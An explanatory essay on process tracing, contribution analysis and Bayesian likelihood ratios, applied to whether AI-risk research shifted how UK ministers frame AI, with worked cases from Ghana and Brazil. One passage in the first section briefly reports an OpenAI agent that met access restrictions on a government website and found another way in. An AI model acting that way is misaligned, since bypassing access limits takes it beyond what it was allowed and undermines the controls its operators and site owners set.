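# Process tracing and contribution analysis as tests of whether research changed how officials see AI risk

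## Why is it hard to show that research changed officials' views?

Process tracing and contribution analysis are two methods for judging what caused an outcome when there is only one case to study and no control group. Political scientists use process tracing to explain particular decisions, such as a change in a government's policy. Contribution analysis comes from the evaluation of public and charitable programmes, where evaluators use it when a programme was only one of several influences on a result. Both methods suit the question of whether research on the dangers of advanced AI led officials to start speaking about those dangers, which matters to people who fund or carry out that research.

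A British example shows the difficulty. In September 2026, an opposition leader asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about a report that the American AI company Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the government's testers. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but "also could be the source of solutions to keeping us safer" (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). He sounded more worried on 30 November, when he told the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who question the Prime Minister, that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office published his view that the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point".

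Several groups could honestly claim that their own contribution to the change was decisive. Researchers could point to de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the directors of the institute, a research body inside the British government, had just sent him. He read part of it to the committee. Companies could point to his conversation the Saturday before with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their own research. Campaigners could point to ControlAI, which works to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and had spent two years briefing parliamentarians. And a few days earlier, a cyberattack that Burnham said AI tools had enabled had hobbled the Department for Work and Pensions.

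### Ideas, events and lobbying

The research in question is mostly conceptual safety work, which supplies arguments, concepts and threat descriptions about advanced AI rather than measurements or tools. Its concepts include loss of control and recursive self-improvement, the term Burnham used for AI that builds better AI without people. Writers described that possibility decades before any company could attempt it. The AI Security Institute does a lot of testing to find out what models can do, but its directors' warning that capabilities might outrun oversight goes beyond any test result and rests partly on argument.

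Framing means how officials describe a problem: the threat they name, the urgency they give it and the remedy they propose. All three look different in Burnham's two statements. In September he named a threat to national security and gave it no particular urgency. In November he named AI beyond human control as an urgent threat and wanted an international agreement that would, among other things, let independent experts check how developers manage risks. The comparison calls for some caution because a short reply to a hostile question will always sound thinner than a prepared statement. Burnham had also given his AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table by September, so the shift may have begun before it appeared in his speeches.

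An event, such as a cyberattack or the release of a new model, is something that happens and that officials can react to without having read any research. Lobbying is direct contact with officials or legislators, whether by a campaign group or a company, that aims to win them over to a position.

In practice, the influence of events and the influence of conceptual work are hard to separate. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, explained his concern by pointing to an incident in Australia. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) had met access restrictions on a government website while looking up spending on medicines, and had found another way in, as LBC reported in *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*. The incident seems to have changed his mind, but his interpretation of it probably also owes something to conceptual work,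 whether or not he has read any. He could have described it as a data breach or as poor website security. Instead, in a speech about keeping humans in charge, he described a machine that went further than anyone had asked.

Lobbyists borrow from research too. The statement that ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign opens by citing AI scientists and Nobel Prize winners on the risk of extinction. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords that superintelligence was the most pressing issue facing humanity, and he thanked ControlAI for its support in preparing the speech. He then cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that might evade human control, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. He credited a lobbyist and an intelligence chief, but both had drawn, at least indirectly,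 on the researchers who developed the idea of AI escaping control.

The same person may do research, advise officials and lobby. Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on making AI systems behave as intended. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and still advises that agency. In a sense, he campaigns too. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued in public lectures that the world should probably slow AI development now. If an American official adopted his view after a conversation with him, an evaluator could classify that conversation as research, official advice or lobbying. In Britain, the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* introduced Jade Leung as both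 the Prime Minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer. Classifying acts is safer than classifying people, because the same person can publish an argument, which is research, and ask a minister to back a bill, which is lobbying, in one week.

### Three questions in one

The claim that research changed officials' views can mean that the research contributed to the change, that the change would not have happened without the research, or that the research had a large effect. Evidence for one of these does not show whether the others are true.

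Burnham quoted the institute's letter in his speech and named its source, so it played a part. It is much less clear whether he needed it, since he might have given much the same warning after the cyberattack and the calls to company heads. Even if he would have spoken without the letter, it could still have made a difference by bringing the speech forward by a month or changing its subject from cyber defence to loss of control.

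Showing that research was necessary, or how large its effect was, requires a claim about what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that for Britain in autumn 2026, and other countries are a poor substitute. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with what President Trump wrote in September, that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Trump could have read the same published arguments, so their availability alone is not enough to change how a leader frames AI. But the two governments differ in so many other ways that the contrast is weak evidence of what research added in Britain.

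Whether a cause looks necessary also depends on how the outcome is worded. If the outcome is "Burnham warned about AI", almost any single cause looks dispensable. If it is "Burnham warned that AI could build itself without human control", fewer causes look dispensable, because he had to get that concept from somewhere. An evaluator who wants research to look important will be tempted to define the outcome narrowly, and a sceptic will be tempted to define it broadly, so they should agree on the wording before they look at the evidence.

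Overdetermination adds to the difficulty. An outcome is overdetermined when several causes were present and each would have been sufficient alone. If the letter and the cyberattack would each have moved Burnham to speak, he would still have spoken if only one of them had been absent. Asking "would it have happened without this?" would then suggest that neither was a cause, although between them they produced the speech. Other cases involve contributory causes, which bring about a result only in combination, and contribution analysis starts from those.

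Without a counterfactual, campaigners' figures can make their influence plausible but can't rule out other causes. ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024 with about three staff and no existing contacts. Sixteen months later it had 125 signatories, as lgonza and a co-author reported in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. They compared this with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest. Both disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. Of the politicians who did not already support the cause, about 48.5% signed after a meeting. It is reasonable to think that the meetings won many of those signatures, but some politicians may have signed because of what they were reading in the news at the time.

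The step from there to the Prime Minister is harder to show. ControlAI briefed the Prime Minister's office, but that was before Burnham held the post. It also had little access to ministers. For the period from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author found about one documented ministerial meeting for ControlAI, against at least 530 for the AI industry and its allies. Those numbers measure access, not whose arguments prevailed. If access decided the matter, ministers would presumably have sounded more like the companies' lobbyists than they did by the end of 2026. In December, Narayan said he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction from AI, LBC reported in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*.

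### Influence that leaves few records

A letter that a Prime Minister reads aloud is unusually good evidence, because most conceptual work reaches officials gradually, through many people and texts, and no single document records its influence. Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use research, described this diffuse influence in 1977. In a passage quoted in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy’s sake*, she wrote that officials use research less to arrive at solutions than "to orient themselves to problems". She later suggested that a shift in how they see a problem might take five or ten years or more.

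This kind of influence leaves little on paper. An adviser might pick up a concept at a seminar, use it in a briefing without a footnote, and move to another job. A month later the minister hears the same concept from a journalist and finds it familiar. If asked years afterwards where the idea came from, either of them will name the most memorable source, which is quite likely to be an event, while the researcher will probably name the research.

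Evaluators have had the same problem in other fields. *What does evidence-informed policymaking look like*, written for Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, draws on a search of more than 900 studies and identifies 124 different measures of how policymakers use evidence. Its list of possible outcomes includes "conceptual outcomes", where evidence reshapes how policymakers understand an issue, which is close to a change of framing. But a disproportionate share of the measures capture attitudes and behaviour around evidence. Many rely on policymakers' own reports, which, according to the paper, often don't match what they do.

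CGIAR, a global network of agricultural research centres, collected 94 plausible claims that its research had influenced policy between 2006 and 2014. Mitch Renkow reviewed the claims, and the network summarised his review in 2018 in *The ‘Policy Pathway’ Matters*. He distinguished whether the research contributed to the policy from whether the policy then improved anyone's life. Evaluators had rigorously assessed only a handful of the claims at both stages. The claims were about budgets, institutions and regulations, which leave more of a paper trail than a change in how a minister thinks about AI.

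### What an experiment can do

Some experiments have tested how research affects policy, and the one in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) is among the strongest. At a national convention in 2016, the researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session on trials showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. The other 937 were not invited. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent such letters.

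Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. They may have been keener or better organised than those who stayed away, so comparing the two groups directly would mislead. The economists instead relied on the invitations, which were randomly assigned. Roughly, they divided the gap in adoption between invited and uninvited municipalities by the difference in attendance that the invitation produced. Attending raised the use of reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points, compared with a rate of 31.7% in the control group, which implies that the invitation itself raised it by about four points. The standard error on the effect of attending is 5.3 points, giving a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

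After the session, the estimates that attending mayors and their tax officials gave of what the letters achieve also came closer to the figure presented there. But the economists could not rule out that a plain recommendation without research behind it would have worked equally well. In a separate experiment, they gave officials the results of studies on early-childhood programmes, and about a quarter of participants did not adjust their estimates.

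Little of this design carries over to one government's outlook on AI. The Brazilian trial had hundreds of mayors on each side of the comparison, all with similar powers, and the researchers could decide who heard the findings. Researchers cannot keep the idea of losing control of AI from half of the British Cabinet. Brazilian mayors seem to have passed what they learned to their own staff, which did not affect the results because the comparison was between municipalities. Inside a single government, the same spread would leave no uninformed group to compare against. The outcome was also simple, since a town either sends reminder letters or does not. The economists chose the letters partly because they are cheap and uncontroversial. Conceptual work mainly has its effect through slower routes, such as research "gradually changing ways of thinking", which the economists say their trial misses.

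A randomised trial could feasibly test one link in the chain. ControlAI could draw lots to decide which MPs to brief first, then compare signatures between the earlier and later groups after six months. This would be far better evidence than a conversion rate, even if some MPs talked to each other in the meantime, but it would not show why a Prime Minister changed his tone.

For that, or for the British government's earlier turn towards AI risk in 2023, the alternative is to examine the steps between research and outcome within the single case. Someone wrote an argument, an adviser passed it on, and a draft of a speech changed. Such acts have dates and sometimes leave documents. The dates alone can rule out some explanations. If a concept appears in a minister's briefing before an incident, the incident did not introduce it. Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by checking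 whether each step between cause and outcome left the evidence it should have left. It uses four kinds of test, which differ in how much a pass or a failure counts. Contribution analysis begins with a written account of how the research, together with other influences, could have helped bring about the outcome. The evaluator then tests that account against the evidence and revises it.

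## How do the tests of process tracing work?

Process tracing starts with a written account of the steps by which the cause could have produced the outcome. The evaluator works out what evidence each step should have left behind, collects that evidence, weighs it and then judges the account as a whole. *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (Punton and Welle, 2015) sets out this procedure for people who evaluate development programmes, condensing a detailed version from a 2013 book by the political scientists Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen. Punton and Welle knew of no completed evaluation that had followed the method in full, so they offered their version only as a starting point.

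### Writing down who did what

Beach and Pedersen build a causal mechanism out of parts, each of which names someone and what they did. "Research influenced policy" does not qualify, because it names no person or action that an evaluator could check. A mechanism for Burnham's warning in November could have four parts: the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to him that capabilities might outrun oversight, his staff gave him the letter, he found the argument persuasive, and he changed what he had planned to tell the committee. Any of these could be false, and the third would be the hardest to check.

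Punton and Welle advise using as few parts in a mechanism as feasible, but each must lead directly to the next, without leaps such as "training will lead to new policies being developed". They would also cut any part that was not necessary for the outcome. A mechanism is much like a theory of change, the chain of steps and assumptions that planners draw up to show how an activity should lead to its intended result. The main difference is that a mechanism is stricter, since every part must be necessary and the evaluator must be able to observe whether it happened.

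Punton and Welle point out that if every part is necessary, the evidence for the whole mechanism is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest part. Confidence in the whole mechanism is usually lower still, because the doubts about each part compound. If an evaluator is 80% confident in each of five parts, given that the earlier parts happened, her confidence in all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. She could merge some parts, but that usually just hides a doubt inside a broader step. Even if she rejects the mechanism, the cause may have worked by another route. If Burnham had never seen the letter, for example, he could still have heard the same argument from his AI adviser.

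Beach and Pedersen distinguish three uses of process tracing. In theory-testing, the evaluator knows the cause and the outcome, has a hypothesis about how one led to the other, and checks it against the case. In theory-building, she has no such hypothesis, or does not yet know the cause, so she gathers evidence first and then looks for a mechanism that fits it. In explaining-outcome process tracing, she starts from an event, such as the outbreak of the First World War, and looks for a set of causes that is enough to account for it, with none that is unnecessary. Theory-testing and theory-building are used to find mechanisms that might operate elsewhere, while the third use is meant to explain only the event itself.

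A funder who asks whether its research changed how Burnham talks about AI is doing theory-testing, and has already chosen the research as the possible cause to test. Someone who asks why Burnham changed how he talks about AI has to look just as hard at the cyberattack and his conversation with the company heads. The second question takes more work to answer, but it is probably safer for anyone with a stake in the answer.

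### What each step should have left behind

For each part, the evaluator lists what she would expect to find if it happened, and what she would expect to find if something else explains the next step. Beach and Pedersen sort the evidence into four kinds:

- Account evidence is the content of what people say or write, for example in an interview or in the minutes of a meeting.
- Trace evidence is something whose mere existence shows that a step took place. Official minutes show that there was a meeting, whatever is in them.
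- Sequence evidence is the order of events in time and place.
- Pattern evidence is statistical. Punton and Welle give the example of employment figures in a case about racial discrimination.

One document can supply several kinds of evidence. The institute's letter is a trace, because it shows that the directors wrote to the Prime Minister. Its text is an account of what they thought, and its date places it in the sequence of events. An evaluator could look for a pattern by counting how often ministers mentioned losing control of AI in each month of 2026. Diffuse influence leaves few traces, so evaluators who study it have to depend more on accounts, which are less reliable.

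### Four tests from two questions

Stephen Van Evera, an American political scientist, proposed using two dimensions, certainty and uniqueness, to judge how much a piece of evidence counts. Certainty is high if the evidence must exist when the explanation is true, and uniqueness is high if the evidence could not exist when the explanation is false. Each of the four combinations of high and low certainty and uniqueness is a test.

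A murder inquiry illustrates the tests. If a killing took place in London, the murderer was in London that day, but so were millions of innocent people. This is a hoop test. The evidence is certain but not unique, and it rules out a suspect who was in Glasgow. Finding a suspect standing over the body with a smoking gun is close to unique, but most murderers aren't found that way, so its absence proves little. Evidence that the suspect had quarrelled with the victim is a straw in the wind, neither certain nor unique. Clear camera footage of the shooting would be doubly decisive, because it would convict the killer and clear everyone else.

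Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, summarised what follows for an explanation and for its rivals when the explanation passes or fails each test.

| Test | Passing: the explanation | Passing: its rivals | Failing: the explanation | Failing: its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind (neither certain nor unique) | Stays relevant but unconfirmed | Weaken slightly | Weakens slightly | Gain slightly |
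| Hoop (certain, not unique) | Stays relevant but unconfirmed | Weaken somewhat | Drops out | Gain somewhat |
| Smoking gun (unique, not certain) | Stands confirmed | Weaken substantially | Weakens somewhat | Gain somewhat |
| Doubly decisive (certain and unique) | Stands confirmed | Drop out | Drops out | Gain substantially |

Collier warned against treating these categories rigidly and noted that social scientists can seldom eliminate an explanation for good. Certainty and uniqueness both come in degrees, which later writers express as a likelihood ratio. Certainty also depends on how well the evaluator has searched. A missing speech draft would count against an explanation that needs one if the Prime Minister's office kept every draft, but it would mean very little if staff routinely deleted them.

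### A campaign in Ghana

Evaluators have returned several times to an example from Ghana, where a coalition of local organisations and the charity Oxfam campaigned for free health care. In March 2011 the coalition published a report on the country's National Health Insurance Scheme. The authority that runs the scheme said it covered about two thirds of the population. The report put the share at less than a fifth, as Moszynski (2011) reported in the medical journal BMJ, in *Oxfam warns countries not to copy Ghana's "flawed" health insurance scheme*. The coalition wanted the government to replace the scheme with tax-funded care.

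Stedman-Bryce (2013), in *Effectiveness Review*, evaluated the campaign for Oxfam using process tracing. Oxfam had its own variant of the method, and its draft protocol, *Process Tracing*, told evaluators to finish by giving the campaign a "contribution score" for each outcome. Punton and Welle later recast his case in Beach and Pedersen's terms, with a simplified mechanism in five parts:

1. Civil society organisations campaign together for free universal health care.
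2. The public becomes aware of the limits of the way Ghana pays for health care.
3. The public demands free universal health care from the government.
4. People in government increasingly support it, because they want public support.
5. The government changes its policies and processes to move towards it.

Even the first part has rival explanations, since the organisations might already have been campaigning together, or another campaign might have brought them together. Evidence of joint events and meetings would support the first part but would not rule out these explanations, so Punton and Welle also wanted evidence about the period before the campaign and about other campaigns at the time.

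Two pieces of evidence were straws in the wind. The coalition's members heard a presentation of the report's findings and could question its authors, and the range and volume of advocacy grew after the report came out. The hoop test was whether there had been much coordinated advocacy for free health care before the report. Extensive earlier coordination would have seriously weakened the claim that the campaign taught the organisations to work together. There had been little, so the claim passed, and the rival explanation, that they were already cooperating, became weaker. Punton and Welle thought the three pieces of evidence together gave reasonable confidence in the claim.

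The smoking gun supported a different claim, that the insurance authority changed how it counted members because of pressure from the campaign. At an international meeting in Geneva, the Ghanaian delegation said the report had been very helpful and had "prompted us to revise our figures". Punton and Welle thought it highly unlikely that the delegation would have said this unless the report had influenced them, especially since the authority had at first dismissed the report. They added that evaluators will rarely find evidence this direct and shouldn't hold out for it.

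### What else could explain the statement?

The report was praised by Sylvester Anemena, who was chief director of the Ministry of Health, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, and did not work for the authority. The attacks on the report came from the managers of the insurance scheme and from the Ghana Health Service. Relations between the ministry and the authority were also poor. Oxfam (2011), replying to the authority's criticisms, cited the ministry's review of the health sector as a source on internal conflict. A ministry official may not have minded crediting a report that embarrassed the authority. He was also speaking in a discussion of how governments monitor health coverage, where it is polite to thank civil society, and the campaign's coordinator was in the room.

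The authority may also have decided to change its method before the March 2011 report. In a statement that GhanaWeb (2012) carried on 1 November 2012, it said that its managers had made the decision in 2010. Until then they had added each year's registrations to the running total, which, according to the full text on MyJoyOnline, would soon have given the scheme more members than Ghana had people. The authority did not mention the campaign. Its communications manager dated the change to "2009/2010" in an interview that the Daily Post reprinted. If these dates are right, the report cannot have prompted the decision.

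Officials also had an earlier source for the criticism. A draft of the ministry's *Ghana Independent Health Sector Review for 2009* (2010) is dated April 2010. In a passage that Oxfam quoted from the 2009 review, the reviewers warned that the figure of 12.1 million card holders was cumulative and that fewer people would hold a valid card.

But the authority had a reason to tell the story this way, since few organisations like to admit that their critics were right. By Oxfam's account, the authority attacked the 18% estimate in its reply of March 2011 but did not answer the charge that its own figure of 62% counted many people more than once. If its managers had already abandoned that method, it is odd that they did not say so. The new method appeared in the authority's annual report for 2010, which staff could have finished after the campaign published its report. The campaign's researchers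 had also been asking the authority for membership data since September 2010, so they might have influenced it before publishing.

The statement therefore seems good evidence that the ministry took notice of the report, but much weaker evidence that the campaign caused the new way of counting. The new figure Anemena gave in Geneva was 34%, almost twice the campaign's estimate, so the government can't simply have adopted the campaign's calculation. A dated minute of the managers' decision would be stronger evidence than the statement.

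Even if the campaign caused the revision, the statement would support little of the five-part mechanism, in which officials change their minds because the public demands free health care. Anemena described officials reacting to a report, with no public involvement. The revision also made the count of members more accurate, which is a much smaller change than making health care free.

Punton and Welle accept that one researcher's straw in the wind may look to another like a smoking gun. Beach and Pedersen recommend specifying the tests before collecting any data, so that nobody can design a test around a quotation they have already found. Punton and Welle doubt that this is always possible, as does Mahoney (2012) in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*. Detectives come across decisive clues they were not looking for, and Mahoney thinks researchers can draw strong conclusions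 from such finds too. That seems right, provided the evaluator tries as hard to explain the clue away as she would if it had counted against her hypothesis.

### Rare and common evidence

A hoop test can rule out an explanation that fails it, but Van Evera wrote that passing one "still leaves the theory in limbo". Mahoney argues that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others, and that passing a harder one counts for more. The difficulty depends on how common the evidence is in general. If the evidence is nearly always there, almost any explanation will pass. If it is rare, a false explanation would usually fail, so passing gives real support.

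One of Mahoney's examples comes from Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen's work on the Indian state of Kerala. If women there had relatively high status, one would expect relatively high female literacy and survival. Kerala had both, which was unusual in India, so Mahoney treats this as a demanding test. The Ghanaian hoop test looks easier by this standard. Most countries at most times have no coordinated campaign about how to finance health care, so it is not surprising to find little coordinated campaigning before the report. The claim would also have passed if the organisations had begun to cooperate for some other reason, such as a new grant. For AI, the weakest hoop test is whether the research was available before the minister spoke, since it nearly always was.

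Mahoney applies the same reasoning to smoking gun tests, where failure is usually thought to weaken an explanation only slightly. Drèze and Sen also considered the claim that people in Kerala ate too little. Severe undernutrition would have confirmed it. Such undernutrition was common in India but comparatively rare in Kerala, so Mahoney thinks this failure counts heavily against the claim. Ministers rarely name the researchers who shaped their views, so a minister's silence about research hardly counts against its influence. If a department normally cites its sources in briefings, but its briefing on losing control of AI cites only news reports, the missing citation is stronger evidence against that influence.

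Several weak tests together can also provide stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Mahoney argues that a false explanation may pass one straw-in-the-wind test by luck but is unlikely to keep passing them. This works only if the tests are reasonably independent of each other. If five campaigners tell the same story because they discussed it with each other, their accounts amount to about one piece of evidence.

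Mahoney also shows how to test whether an outcome would have happened without a cause. If the cause was necessary for an intermediate step, and that step was necessary for the outcome, then the cause was necessary for the outcome. His example comes from the historian Barrington Moore, who argued that England could not have become a parliamentary democracy while it still had a traditional peasantry. Moore also argued that this peasantry would have survived without the enclosure movement, which broke up the villages of small farmers. If both claims are true, England needed the enclosures to become a parliamentary democracy.

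The same reasoning could apply to Burnham. He could not have warned that AI might improve itself without the concept of self-improvement. This link is almost a truism, which Mahoney considers useful because truisms are hard to dispute. The other link, that he would not have had the concept without conceptual research, is much harder to defend. Heads of companies whose systems already write much of their own code might have arrived at the idea by themselves. Even if both links held, they would show only that the literature as a whole was necessary, not that any one paper or letter was.

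### Rivals that can both be true

The columns for rivals in Collier's table rest on the assumption that if one explanation is true, the others must be false. Sherry Zaks, another political scientist, challenged this in 2017. Two years later, Collier endorsed her point in an addendum to his article and wrote that the tests are far more valuable when researchers allow for it. Her framework keeps mutually exclusive rivals as one type and adds three more, which she calls coincident, congruent and inclusive. Evidence for one explanation then need not count against another, so an evaluator has to work out how the explanations relate before judging what a test result implies for the rivals.

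In Ghana, the authority's managers may have decided to change the method in 2010, then moved faster or published the lower figure more openly because the campaign had embarrassed them. The authority's statement and Anemena's could then both be true, and evidence for one would not weaken the other much. But if managers made the original decision before the report existed, the report cannot have prompted it. An evaluator therefore has to specify what the campaign is supposed to have caused.

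The letter and the cyberattack could both have influenced Burnham. The attack may have made him want to speak about AI, and the letter may have given him the subject. In that case, a draft speech with passages copied from the letter would be a smoking gun for the letter's influence but would barely weaken the cyberattack explanation. An evaluator who treated the two explanations as mutually exclusive would wrongly conclude from the draft that the attack had not mattered.

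### Is any test doubly decisive?

A doubly decisive test should confirm one explanation and eliminate all the others. Mahoney notes that this takes several tests, even with only one piece of evidence. The evaluator has to show why the evidence could not exist unless her explanation were true, and then show separately why each rival cannot be true given the evidence.

Ingo Rohlfing, a German political scientist, argued in 2014 that the usual reading of the test confuses unique evidence with contradiction between explanations. Evidence is unique when only one explanation gives an evaluator reason to expect it, but the other explanations may imply nothing about it. Two explanations contradict each other only when they imply opposite things about the same fact, so that one of them has to be wrong.

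If an evaluator found a memo from April 2011 in which a manager at the authority recommended the new method and cited the campaign's report, it would be close to unique evidence of the report's influence, because it is hard to see why anyone would write it if the report had played no part. But it would not rule out the rival explanation that the ministry's review had already persuaded the other managers, since that could be true whether or not one of them also cited the campaign. If the report prompted the decision, the managers made it after 9 March 2011, when the coalition launched the report. If the authority's account is true, they made it in 2010. By contrast with the memo, a reliable minute with either date would count strongly against one of these two explanations, but it would confirm the other only if no further rival fitted the same date. A decision in April 2011, for example, might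 have followed pressure from a foreign donor.

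## How far should each piece of evidence move us?

Two evaluators could disagree about whether the Ghanaian official's praise for the campaign's report is a smoking gun or a straw in the wind. They would differ on how likely he was to praise it if it had changed nothing. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability theory, shows how each estimate of that probability affects how far his praise should move us.

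### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A confidence of 0.5 in an explanation corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, 0.8 to odds of 4 to 1, and 0.9 to odds of 9 to 1. An evaluator's confidence before she considers a piece of evidence is her prior, and her confidence afterwards is her posterior. In odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the evaluator's confidence unchanged, a higher ratio raises it, and a lower one reduces it.

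Suppose, with invented probabilities, that two evaluators start at even odds that the report prompted the new membership figures. The first gives the Ghanaian official a 0.30 chance of crediting the report in public if it did and a 0.02 chance if it did not. The ratio is 15, which raises her confidence to about 0.94. The second agrees on 0.30 but thinks politeness alone would have produced such a remark one time in ten, so his ratio is 3 and his confidence rises only to 0.75. They could narrow the gap by checking how often Ghanaian delegations thanked charities at other international meetings.

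The evidence in this calculation is that the official said something, whether or not it was true. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017), the political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman recommend defining all testimony this way. In their example, a president's adviser says that Congress passed a pension reform because the president had appealed to the public. The adviser would probably say this if it were true, but would also have a good reason to say it if the president's chief of staff had bribed members of Congress. Hearing it should therefore raise an evaluator's confidence in that explanation only modestly.

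Each piece of evidence has a second ratio, for when the evaluator looks for it and does not find it. If the probability of the evidence is p when the explanation is true and q when it is false, the ratio is p/q for finding it and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for not finding it. Van Evera's four tests correspond to different values of p and q. In a hoop test, p is close to 1, so the ratio for a failure is close to zero, while the ratio for a pass is modest unless q is small. In a smoking-gun test, q is close to zero, so the ratio for a pass is very large. Both ratios are extreme in a doubly decisive test and close to 1 in a straw-in-the-wind test. Mahoney's point about rare evidence also applies here, because a hoop test becomes harder to pass by luck as q falls and gradually turns into a doubly decisive test.

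Since there are no sharp boundaries between the tests, Fairfield and Charman consider the names unnecessary. Barbara Befani, who develops evaluation methods, still uses them as shorthand. But she writes in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes* (2021) that seeing people in her workshops confuse hoop tests with smoking guns helped convince her that evaluators needed the formula.

### A report and a strategy

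Befani (2020) works through a case close to the question of whether research influenced officials in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*. An organisation publishes a report, and an institution later adopts a strategy on the same subject. She considers the claim that one influenced the other too vague to test. She replaces it with the claim that the institution used this report in a specific way to produce a particular document, which then informed one section of the strategy.

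She estimates how probable each of three observations would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Each calculation in the table starts from a confidence of 0.5. The ratios and the confidence after a failed search come from applying the arithmetic above to her estimates.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio if found | Confidence if found | Ratio if absent | Confidence if absent |
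|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly similar content | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Large amounts of matching text | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Institution received confidential drafts | 0.70 | 0.15 | 4.7 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Similar content is the hoop test. Finding it raises the evaluator's confidence only from 0.5 to 0.66, because many institutions may hold the same position without having read the report. If she finds no similarity, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.50, or 0.1, and her confidence falls to 0.09. Matching text is the smoking gun. Long identical passages would be rare without influence, so finding them raises her confidence from 0.5 to 0.91. Their absence lowers it only to 0.34, since an institution can take ideas from a report without copying its sentences.

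Befani classifies the exchange of drafts as a straw in the wind, but finding it has more than twice the effect of finding similar content. Not finding it also weakens the claim more than not finding similar content does. A reader who knew only the labels would probably have expected otherwise.

If the evaluator finds all three, she multiplies the ratios. The product of 1.9, 10 and 4.7 is about 89, so even odds become 89 to 1, a confidence of about 0.99. A sceptic who began at 0.1 would reach 0.91, and one who began at 0.01 would reach only 0.47. Fairfield and Charman therefore suggest that researchers can report only the ratios and let readers supply their own priors.

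Evidence can also conflict. If the evaluator finds matching text but no broad similarity in content, the ratios of 10 and 0.1 cancel out and her confidence returns to 0.5. Befani then changes the probabilities slightly, to 0.3 and 0.1 for the matching text and 0.97 and 0.4 for the similar content. These are still a smoking gun and a hoop test, but the same two findings now lead to a confidence of 0.13. Befani concludes that a verdict of "mixed evidence" can hide a fairly clear answer. Her example also shows that modest changes to four guesses can turn an open question into a probable no. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that when evidence points in different directions, small changes in the probabilities can decide which explanation wins.

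### Linked evidence

An evaluator can multiply the ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false. This means that learning one piece doesn't change how much the evaluator expects another. Befani assumes independence for her three observations only to illustrate the method. She notes that an evaluator who already knew that the institution had received drafts would be less surprised to find similar content.

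The general rule is to multiply the probability of the first piece by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose the evaluator begins with the exchange of drafts, at a ratio of 4.7. That exchange may make matching text more likely even if the claim is false, because the institution's staff could have added their own wording to the report when they commented on it. If the probability of matching text when the claim is false rises from 0.05 to 0.15, its ratio falls from 10 to 3.3. Documents that share long passages nearly always have similar content too, so the ratio for similarity is about 1. The combined ratio falls from 89 to about 16 and confidence from 0.99 to 0.94, so the chance that the claim is wrong rises from about 1 in 90 to about 1 in 17.

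Befani offers several ways to handle linked evidence. The evaluator can treat the linked items as one observation and estimate a single pair of probabilities for it. The evaluator can also multiply the ratios but discount them according to how closely the items are connected, a method Befani was still developing in 2020. A third option is to estimate each probability conditional on the items before it, as in the calculation above. Befani has found this option mostly impractical in real evaluations, partly because people's estimates tend to be inconsistent when the order of the evidence changes.

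In principle, the order in which we consider the evidence makes no difference, because the joint probability of two facts is the same whichever comes first. Fairfield and Charman therefore treat a result that changes with the order as a sign that the researcher has made a mistake, and advise choosing whichever order makes the reasoning easiest. But the result is sure to stay the same only if the researcher's probability estimates are consistent with each other.

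Two pieces of evidence can be linked even when neither caused the other. In an example from Fairfield and Charman, an informant tells a researcher a story in December 2005, and she then finds the same story in a newspaper from the previous May. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the informant may have read the article. Because she has already heard the story, the researcher should be less surprised to find it in print, and under many explanations the article will add less than it would have alone.

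Sometimes pieces of evidence depend on each other only if the claim is false. Befani gives the example of staff who want an evaluator to believe that their organisation had influence. If it did, they can say what happened. If it did not, they have more reason to agree on a story beforehand. Suppose each of three employees has a 0.8 probability of crediting the report if it had influence and a 0.3 probability if it did not. If they answer independently and all credit the report, the likelihood ratio is 0.512/0.027, or about 19, and confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If they would have coordinated a false story, the chance that all three tell it is closer to 0.3 than to 0.027. At 0.3, the ratio is about 1.7 and confidence rises only to 0.63.

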